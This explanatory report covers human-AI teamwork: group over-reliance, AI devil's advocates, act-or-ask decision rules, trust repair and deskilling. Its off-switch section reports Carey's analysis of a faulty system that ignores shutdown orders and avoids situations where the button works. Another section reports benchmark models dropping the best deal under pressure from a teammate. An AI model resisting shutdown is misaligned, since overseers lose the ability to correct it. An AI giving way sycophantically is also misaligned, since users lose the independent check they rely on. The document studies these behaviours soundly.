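Discussion might protect a group from bad AI advice, since only one member has to notice the error, but it might also spread the error if the first person to speak trusts the system. Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and a sequel as evidence that groups can over-rely on AI. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, who gave a system a nominally equal say in a group's decision and found that it often played only a marginal role because it handled social nuances poorly.

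The newer experiments do not settle which is more typical, because Gor and colleagues studied only teams and Tsuchiya and Baba studied only individuals. The teams were misled far less often, but they were experts answering factual questions, while the individuals were predicting strangers' behaviour from a few details.

Voting can make a group better or worse than its members at rejecting wrong recommendations, because it exaggerates whatever tendency the members already have. Suppose three people vote on whether to accept a wrong recommendation, and each would accept it 40% of the time, independently of the others. The majority then accepts it 35.2% of the time, so the group does slightly better than its members. If each would accept it 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 64.8% of the time and the group does slightly worse.

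Giving the system its own vote makes a bigger difference. If it replaces one of three people who decide by majority, its recommendation passes when either of the other two accepts it. If each person would accept a wrong recommendation 40% of the time, it passes 64% of the time, compared with 35.2% when three people vote and the system only advises. Two doctors and a program that decide by majority are therefore much more exposed to the program's errors than three doctors who treat its output as advice.

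### An AI devil's advocate

Groups have long tried to protect dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the view that is gaining support. But the advocate often doesn't believe the objections, may not know what the silent members think, and may damage their career by challenging powerful colleagues. A program doesn't face that last risk. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues used a large language model to build a devil's advocate for groups, and several teams have since tried variations.

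In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues gave some groups a facilitator that ran on GPT-5. After each message, the model scored from 0 to 100 how useful each of three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or arguing for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score was above 70, the facilitator posted a message. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't identify the right candidate.

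Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate. The figure was 56.5% (26 of 46 groups) both when a facilitator wrote to the whole group and when one wrote to each member privately. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups that got private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant improvement. People also preferred the shared facilitator, and some who got private messages disliked that each member was told something different.

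This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the devil's advocate in particular. The researchers did not test the three interventions separately, so the summaries or the encouragement may have produced most of the gain. A group also counted as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, even though the system was meant to slow down agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer.

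The participants in that experiment were equals, but in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate joined groups that included a junior member. One junior said afterwards that it made them feel less alone, because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The effect on decisions was subtle, though, and another junior thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the effort and decide without AI.

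### An AI that speaks for the minority

A devil's advocate makes up its own objections, which may not be the ones a silent member has in mind. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a system that a dissenting member could message privately. It would reword the message and post it to the group as its own opinion.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior". Participants were told that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, but everyone received the same pay. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader, with instructions that led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the discussions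 with AI, the system posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages among its counterarguments, so that nobody could tell them apart. Only the junior knew about the private channel.

The counterarguments alone made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, and no less safe in speaking up, according to *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which summarises the experiment. The private channel increased the juniors' participation, but it also made them feel less safe and less satisfied and added to their mental workload. This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that a junior whose message goes out under the system's name can't defend it as her own when her seniors dismiss it. Across the experiment, the final decision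 matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

The tasks had no right answer, so that figure does not show that the groups decided badly, and the experiment can't show whether hearing more dissent improves decisions. Lee and colleagues had warned that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

The relay also gives the system unearned influence. If the junior is often right, the seniors will credit the system with her good judgement and may trust it more on questions where its own answers are only guesses. If she is often wrong, they may start to ignore the system's own warnings. Either way, they can no longer judge the system by its record, because part of that record is hers. They also can't ask the person behind a message what she knows, which is the most useful question to ask in a hidden-profile problem.

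Even an AI system that openly plays devil's advocate can acquire too much influence. It can keep producing fluent objections to anything, and a group may come to treat a lack of objections as approval. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's output even if the machine doesn't understand its role. A rule that no decision goes ahead until the system has run out of objections would give its output that authority. Córdova and colleagues worry that groups that get used to a facilitator will gradually become worse at organising their own discussions.

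A group can avoid some of this by labelling the system's objections as machine-made, limiting how many it raises, and having each member write down a judgement and any facts only they know before the system posts anything. Protecting a lone junior is harder. With an honest anonymous channel, the seniors would still know that a message came from a colleague, and in a group of four they could easily guess which one.

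## How far the system should defer to people

A system that can act on its own has to judge how far to rely on the people it works with. It can act, ask first, give way when somebody objects, or keep to its decision despite the objection. Designers sometimes settle this in advance by fixing a level of automation, but many systems choose case by case. They do this using an estimate of how often the person is right, whether or not the designers made that estimate explicit, and don't need an attitude such as trust towards anyone.

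### When to act and when to ask

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. From the text of each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz's rule was to choose whichever option had the highest expected utility, which for acting is

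p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action),

where p is the probability that the user wants the action. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form.

Suppose the user wants an action with probability p, and that a wanted action is worth 10 points, an unwanted one loses 40, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking loses 2 because it interrupts the user. Acting is then worth 50p − 40 on average, and asking is worth 10p − 2 if the user always answers correctly. The program should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 95%, and act when it is higher. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help then does more harm.

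People also give wrong answers. Suppose an email proposes a meeting on "Tuesday", which could mean this week or next, and the assistant has to book one of the two. The right date earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 40. Asking loses 2 and leaves the choice to the user. If she picks the right date 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 3 points. Booking the likelier date without asking is worth 50p − 40 points, where p is now the assistant's confidence in that date, so it beats asking only when p is above 86%.

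| How often the user is right | Value of asking | Confidence above which the assistant should act |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7 | 94% |
| 90% | 3 | 86% |
| 80% | −2 | 76% |

Asking the least accurate user loses points on average. If the assistant could leave the meeting unbooked without losing points, it should never ask her, and should book a date only when it is more than 80% confident.

The assistant scores lower if it either underestimates or overestimates the user's accuracy. If it thinks a user who is right 98% of the time is right only 80% of the time, it will act when it is 80% confident and gain nothing on average, although asking would have gained 7 points. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will ask when it is 90% confident and lose 2 points, although acting would have gained 5. The calculation also assumes that the user is equally accurate on every case. If the emails that confuse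 the assistant also confuse the user, asking helps least in the cases where the assistant is most likely to ask.

### The off-switch game

A system that asks before acting gives a person the chance to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system has a reason to give people that chance. In their game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much the action is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the game as a model of any case in which a system can defer a decision to a human supervisor, so switching the robot off can represent an ordinary veto.

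Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would approve the action only when it is good, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot's own best guess is right 60% of the time, so with these stakes it should defer to anyone who is right more often than that.

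Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about the action. If she approved or refused at random, waiting would be worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to act.

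The people in the paper's own model err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that a person approves an action worth U is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β)),

where a larger β means a less rational person. With β = 5, she makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the action would gain or lose 10 points, but 45% of the time when it would gain or lose 1. This is a kinder assumption than a fixed error rate, since she seldom makes the expensive mistakes. The paper also gives a case in which a system should not defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool knows quite well what it is supposed to do, and the toddler could not tell a fault from normal driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

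A robot that is too uncertain about what people want can't tell which action to propose, so designers shouldn't make systems as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait and less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The gain from deferring can also be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. But if Rob mishears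 a yes as a no, or a no as a yes, more than about once in 80 answers, Rob does better not to ask. Neth adds that an agent that gives special weight to the worst case may refuse even free information, because the information could mislead it.

Alice knows everything relevant to her choice, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which each side knows something the other does not. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code works on. The four combinations are equally likely.

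| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (the deletion fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1 point. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Even a perfectly rational person is therefore not always worth consulting. However, if the assistant could tell her which version the code fits, she could decide every case correctly and the average would rise to 2. This matches the paper's result that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Partial improvements have less predictable effects, and Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel of communication,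 or a better-informed person, can make the best-performing assistant ask less often.

### Obedience and mistaken models

The same question arises when a person gives an order instead of a veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants and acts on that. A self-driving car, for example, should yield to a driver who takes the wheel because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches to manual driving by accident. The researchers proved that, with a correct model of the person, the robot that infers her wishes does at least as well as the obedient one, and better if she is not perfectly rational, though it must sometimes disobey her to do better.

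The robot's model of the person may be wrong, though. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot chose between ten actions, which differed in features the person might care about. When the robot's model left out some of these features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always followed orders. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward a model with too many features rather than too few.

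They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever it concludes from them, and checks whether its model can explain each order taken alone. A good model should nearly always do so, so if it fails to explain many of the orders, it is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots whose models lacked features, without worsening the results of the others.

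A deeper error can prevent the robot from learning from orders at all. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagined a 10% chance that a programmer had written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in a system's account of what people value. Half the time, the person's wishes make this error disastrous. The faulty system calculates a large gain from the harmful action whatever the person says, so it ignores her instruction to shut down. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all cases. That averages to a loss of 2.5 points per case, while the best outcome is worth only 2.

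If the programmers instead force the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9 points. But this protection fails if the system can avoid situations where the button works, and the faulty version has a strong incentive to avoid them. Carey argues that a shutdown command should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

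*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the off-switch result only for a system that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and a correct model of people as the source of that goal. For a system that treats its goal as settled, a veto is only an obstacle to that goal. Since nobody can be sure that a complicated system meets these conditions, it makes sense to treat stopping differently from other disagreements. An assistant can weigh a user's choice of date against its own evidence, but it should shut down when an authorised person tells it to, even if it calculates that she is wrong. Somebody has to decide beforehand who is authorised, so that a toddler, for example, does not control the switch.

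These models describe how an ideal agent would reason. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models defer too much or too little.

### Giving way too easily

A language model is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when a user objects. Suppose a model is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and its user on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 32.5% of the questions, and the model is right in about two-thirds of those cases. If the model always defers to the user, the final answers are right 75% of the time, the same as if the user had worked alone.

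She may also become too confident, as a team does when radiologists copy their program. When she and the model reach the same answer independently, they are right 94% of the time, but if the model always defers to her, its agreement adds no evidence beyond her own opinion.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to pressure from a teammate. In earlier work they cite, models changed their answers to agree with a user. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, refusing unsafe shortcuts and handling conflict. A model does each task first alone with all the facts, then with a well-behaved teammate, and then with one who causes trouble. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure reflects how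 it works with others rather than a lack of ability.

In the conflict tasks, the model and a teammate divide resources, and the goal is to maximize the total value to both sides. In one task, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points. The other group's leader, who wanted water and firewood for a sick grandfather, threatened to walk away, and the model accepted his split, worth 37.

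This was typical of the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Situation | Best split reached | Teammate's weaker offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with both sides' needs in view | 100% | – |
| With a normal teammate | 84% | 6% |
| With a teammate who pushed and threatened to leave | 14% | 81% |

The models had noticed the problem. Under pressure, the flagship models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs. Across all 18 models in the study, the model had pushed back at least once in 86% of the cases where it gave in. More reasoning didn't help either. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when set to reason for longer.

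Yet the same flagship models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pressed them to take an unsafe shortcut. They gave way more easily on value than on safety, perhaps because developers train them hard on safety. Holding firm was not associated with being a good teammate in general. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest score of any model on conflict but one of the lowest overall.

The 14% figure understates how good the models' decisions were, because the deals they accepted were worth 95% of the best total on average. If a breakdown in the camping talks would have left both groups with nothing, holding out for 39 points instead of accepting a certain 37 would have been worthwhile only if the chance of the other leader leaving was below about 5%. A negotiator who found the threat credible might well settle. People did no better on similar tasks. Of the 13 human pairs whose negotiations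 supplied some of the tasks, one reached the best deal, although each person was bargaining for their own points, not the joint total.

The difficult teammate in the benchmark followed a script, threats included. It spoke fixed lines in a fixed order, and language models classified each reply to determine which line came next. Every model therefore faced the same pressure, which makes the comparison between models fair. But a real colleague might soften after a good explanation, find a new argument or actually leave, and Wu and colleagues accept that real teammates vary more. The other teammates were also language models. The results are good evidence that current models yield to a persistent partner, but weaker evidence of how often they would yield to a person at work or what the consequences would be.

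### Distrusting people too readily

A system can also rely on people too little. In the scheduling example, an assistant that underestimates its user stops asking her questions. Without her answers, it can't learn that she is usually right. The trivia teams that muted an agent too early had a similar problem.

The same error does more damage when a system judges people who have no say in the decision. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) calls a system distrustful if its designers care much more about avoiding trust in a dishonest person than about avoiding the rejection of an honest one. A lender, for instance, sees every loan that goes unpaid but never sees the repayments rejected applicants would have made.

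Indiana automated its welfare decisions to cut costs and fraud, and thousands of people lost benefits to which they were entitled. The official reason was "failure to cooperate", which could mean as little as a missing signature. In the Netherlands, a machine-learning system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits wrongly flagged many families, some of whom fell into heavy debt or lost custody of their children. In Britain, faulty accounting software reported shortfalls at post offices, and more than 700 of the people who ran them were prosecuted. That software was not AI, and it only reported the shortfalls. The Post Office itself concluded that these people were dishonest, because it trusted the program over them.

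Such errors can be common and hard to notice. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claimants are dishonest, and that a program flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It flags 670 people, of whom 180 are dishonest and 490, nearly three-quarters, are honest. Officials who already believed that one claimant in 15 was a cheat would expect about that many flags, and would conclude that the program works. Knowles and colleagues describe this as circular, since the officials' prior distrust keeps them from seeing the evidence against it.

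The researchers also argue that distrust provokes distrust. People whom a system wrongly treats as dishonest may come to resent the system, and have less reason to act reliably if they get no credit for it. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why much of the public distrusts AI. They present this as a new theory, drawing on social science about trust between people, so it still has to be tested against other explanations, such as doubt about whether the systems work.

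Their remedy, "humble trust", is to count the harm of misplaced distrust when setting the threshold. If paying a dishonest claim is nine times as bad as refusing an honest one, a program should pay only when it is at least 90% sure that the claimant is honest. If the two errors are equally bad, it should pay when it is more than 50% sure. The lower threshold lets more fraud through, so the choice depends on the agency's goals, as it does when a screening unit sets its threshold for recalling women.

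### What makes a system a workable partner

Even a system with good estimates of everyone's accuracy could be hard to work with. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that team members must be able to predict and direct one another, and that each should make its status and intentions clear to the others.

The act-or-ask rule can make an assistant hard to predict. If the assistant adjusts its thresholds to the user and the moment, it may ask about a meeting on Monday and book a similar one on Tuesday without asking. When it says nothing, the user can't tell whether it was confident enough to act or missed the email. LookOut partly addressed this. In manual mode, the program could show a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could point at the icon to see what it would have done. This let them learn how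 it behaved before they let it act alone.

LookOut was also easy to direct. Users could call it up with a click, dismiss it, correct its guesses, or set how confident it had to be before asking them or acting. A user who knows how harmful a mistake would be can set these levels accordingly, while the program can only estimate the harm. But the settings don't protect her if the program's confidence is badly calibrated.

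Openness about intentions matters most when the system defers to a person. An assistant can accept a colleague's plan and still say that it expects a different plan to work better, and why. The colleague still makes the decision, and the team has a record of the disagreement to check against the result.

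## Keeping trust up to date and repairing it after errors

A record of who was right is useful only if people revise their trust as the record grows. They often revise it too little, or too sharply after one bad error. Meanwhile, the AI system and their own skills may change.

### How trust forms and changes

People have some trust in a system before they see it work. A widely used model divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about this particular system, from reading about it or using it. A hospital can't do much about its doctors' dispositions, but it can decide what they learn about a new program before they use it with patients.

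Early information about a system affects how people react to its later errors. In driving simulators, people's trust in an automated car fell when it malfunctioned, then recovered after another stretch of road without a malfunction. Trust did not fall significantly among a dozen drivers who had learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and had gone through one in practice.

Much of the early research on learned trust used a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could leave the controllers on automatic or work them by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. The model that best explained how much operators used the three automatic controllers combined their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control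 and a personal bias towards automatic or manual control. It accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. Lee and Moray also modelled the choice between manual and automatic control using trust and self-confidence.

A doctor who stops using a program may therefore have lost trust in it, or she may have become more confident in herself. Her hospital would need to respond differently in each case, but it can't tell from usage figures which one has occurred. In another of Lee's experiments, operators monitored controllers more often if they distrusted them. This is a sensible use of their time, but it also means people may take longest to notice when a system they trust gets worse.

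### A model of trust after successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, one for successes (a) and one for failures (b). The predicted level of trust is

a ÷ (a + b).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed but possibly different amount to b. Suppose a user starts with a = 8 and b = 2, as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures, and each success adds 1 to a.

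| | Failure counts as 1 | Failure counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| After ten successes | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 |
| After one failure | 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86 | 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.90 | 9 | 45 |

Extra weight on failures also has a permanent effect. If a system succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f),

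where s and f are the weights on a success and a failure. For a system that is right 90% of the time, equal weights lead to trust of 0.90. If failures count five times as much, trust settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, however long the user works with the system. She may have good reason to fear failures more than she values successes. But she would do better to keep her estimate of reliability accurate and demand a higher level of reliability before relying on the system. Otherwise she may count the harm of a failure twice.

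Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's earlier model. Its accuracy was helped by learning each person's weights from their first ten ratings and then receiving a new rating every ten trials. The model fitted poorly for one group whose trust swung up and down, and for four participants who reported almost no trust throughout.

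Many people don't adjust their stated trust after every result. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of 7,200 trials. On average, people changed their estimates by about half as much as a Bayesian calculation recommended, but when they did make a change, it was nearly the full recommended amount.

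Some of this may be reasonable. A user with totals of 8 for successes and 2 for failures who sees one more success should raise her estimate from 80% to 82%, a change too small to be worth moving a slider. A failure should lower it to 73%, and people did change their estimates more often when a result was far from what they expected. But small changes like these don't justify every unchanged estimate. Participants who never changed an estimate started about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy and stayed there, while the others started about as far away but reduced the gap to 21 points by the end of a task. Biswas and colleagues suggest trying cumulative summaries of performance, since a summary of the last fifty cases may persuade someone who ignores each individual case.

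### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

After an error, designers can wait for new successes to rebuild trust or program the system to respond. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives typical wording for a robot that has delivered something to the wrong room. In a short explanation, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In a longer one, it says a smudge on its cameras caused the error and that staff have cleaned the lens. In an apology, it also promises that the mistake won't happen again. In a denial, it says it made no mistake and blames the room information it received.

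Experiments have not found one way to repair trust that works best in every situation. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), an apology that accepts blame can restore more trust than a denial, and denial sometimes does worse than saying nothing. But when a robot departed from a person's directions in an experiment by Bai and Chen, the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. Whether blaming something else helps or backfires may depend on whether people believe it.

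*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review which found that apologies repair trust better soon after an error and that explanations work less well after a severe one. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as errors accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler response. A designer should therefore avoid promising that an error won't recur unless somebody has fixed the cause.

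Even a fairly successful apology leaves much of the lost trust unrestored. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. When the robot delivered materials successfully, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 points. Trust fell to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face, recovering 44% of the loss. In the information-gathering task, 38% of the lost trust returned after the apology. Some of that trust might have returned without an apology, and these before-and-after figures don't measure how much.

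*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained the error. They disagreed about which apology suited a hallucination, in which the chatbot presents something false as fact. The experiment had no condition without an apology, and people may like an apology without changing how much they rely on the chatbot.

A system can also lose trust when it has a good reason to refuse a request. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires could only be put out by both of them together. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone evacuate, but the player could not see this. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

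| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy." | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the immediate drop in trust, but trust later recovered almost completely in the group that received it. An experimenter who measured trust only once, just after the refusal, would have concluded that explanations don't help.

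The result is less clear than it looks in the table. "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative, so some of the difference may come from politeness. On a longer trust questionnaire, which the players completed before and after the game, the two groups' scores fell by similar amounts (6.4 and 5.8 points). Only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant, which Webb and colleagues emphasise, but with 19 people in each group, that is weak evidence that the groups differed.

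### When trust should stay lost

These experiments mostly treat a rise in trust as a success. That is reasonable in the firefighting game, because the robot had behaved well and the players lacked the information to see it. But sometimes the user's trust was too high before the error. Suppose a user's trust in a system is 0.90 and the system is right only 70% of the time. One failure with a weight of 5 lowers her trust to 0.72, which is close to the system's actual accuracy. Although she overreacted to a single error, an apology that restored her trust to 0.90 would leave her worse off.

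A repair is justified if it gives the user accurate information about how the system will perform. The message about the smudged camera meets this standard if a smudge really caused the error and staff really cleaned the lens. An apology alone doesn't meet it, because a system can apologise without becoming more reliable. A denial meets it if it is true. If somebody typed in the wrong room number, the user can learn little about the robot's navigation from the error, and an apology from the robot would mislead her.

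A language model can write a plausible explanation of an error without access to its cause, so its explanations need particular care. Similarly, GPT-4 wrote justifications for another model's predictions in the experiment by Li and colleagues. An organisation can avoid this problem by having the system acknowledge the error immediately and leaving the explanation to whoever investigates it.

### Keeping trust good enough for the task

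Webb and Hunt treat repairing trust after a breach as only one part of managing it. The wider aim, which they call trust satisficing, is to keep trust high enough for the task. The level needed varies, so a team may have to raise its trust even when nothing has gone wrong. A slow rover mapping an empty building can work alone if its team trusts it, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs a person in control.

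When a team trusts a robot less than a task requires, it has two main options. It can raise its trust, for instance through an explanation or a run of successes, or it can lower the requirement by giving people more control. Webb and Hunt also want teams to lower trust deliberately when a robot is about to attempt something beyond its abilities, for example by issuing a warning. They recommend writing down before a mission who is responsible for what and under what conditions the robot's autonomy will change.

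In the Beta example, trust stands at 0.72 after the failure with a weight of 5. That is enough for the team to carry on without repair if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm, the team needs 0.90, as in the benefit claims example, so a person should take over. The system can then rebuild its record under supervision. However, easy tasks may provide little evidence about hard ones. A rover could map a hundred empty buildings without showing whether it can move safely through a crowd.

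Lowering the requirement has limits as well. The person who takes over needs time and skill, and a firefighter who is already searching a building may have neither for steering a drone. A team's trust in a robot may also be "good enough" for them to keep working together even though the robot isn't reliable enough for the task. Webb and Hunt recognise the danger of over-trust, but a team that watches only for falling trust would miss it.

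Their scheme also depends on estimating trust while people work, without interrupting them with questionnaires. They propose using signs like how often people delegate tasks or override the robot. In one of their earlier experiments, 22 people each searched a large room with two rovers, which at one point stopped responding. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the rover they used most. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Movement data could reveal a gradual loss of trust before anyone complains, but a correlation among 22 people is a weak basis for changing a robot's autonomy during a fire. Webb and Hunt present the scheme as an outline and accept that its measurements need firmer evidence.

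### When an update changes the system

Trust usually becomes more stable with experience. This is useful if the system stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume, but developers update most AI systems. Suppose a long-time user has totals of 180 for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, so her trust is 0.90, and an update reduces the system's accuracy to 60%. After 50 more cases, 30 right and 20 wrong, her trust is 210 ÷ 250, or 0.84. If she had scaled her old totals down to 18 and 2 when the update arrived, her trust would be 48 ÷ 70, or 0.69. Discounting old evidence makes her trust less stable but lets it adjust faster.

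Even an update that improves a system can cause problems by changing which cases it gets wrong. Suppose a doctor has 100 cases of type A and 100 of type B, and her own judgement is right 80% of the time on both. She has learned to follow the system on type A and rely on herself on type B.

| | Program right on A | Program right on B | Program alone | Doctor with her old habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
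| Before the update | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| After the update | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 80% |

The program has improved by ten percentage points, but the doctor's decisions have become 7.5 points less accurate. If she now followed the program on type B, she would be right 87.5% of the time again. But if she hears only that the new version is better, she has no reason to change.

In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that updates that made a system more accurate could make the team less accurate if they introduced errors where people had learned to trust the system. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which protects users' habits but can make the system somewhat less accurate. This may be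 worthwhile when the update is a small improvement, but for a large one it probably makes more sense to retrain the users.

Those were small models that predicted things like loan defaults. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) later compared two versions of a large language model. GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime from composite numbers 84% of the time in March 2023 and 51% of the time in June. Both versions are long obsolete, but users face the same difficulty today because the provider can still change a hosted model without changing anything on their screens.

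### When people's own skills change

Trust can also go out of date because the user changes. Whether a doctor relies on the program depends partly on her confidence in her own judgement. If she rarely works without the program, that confidence may be based on skills she no longer has.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI software for spotting adenomas at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and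 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

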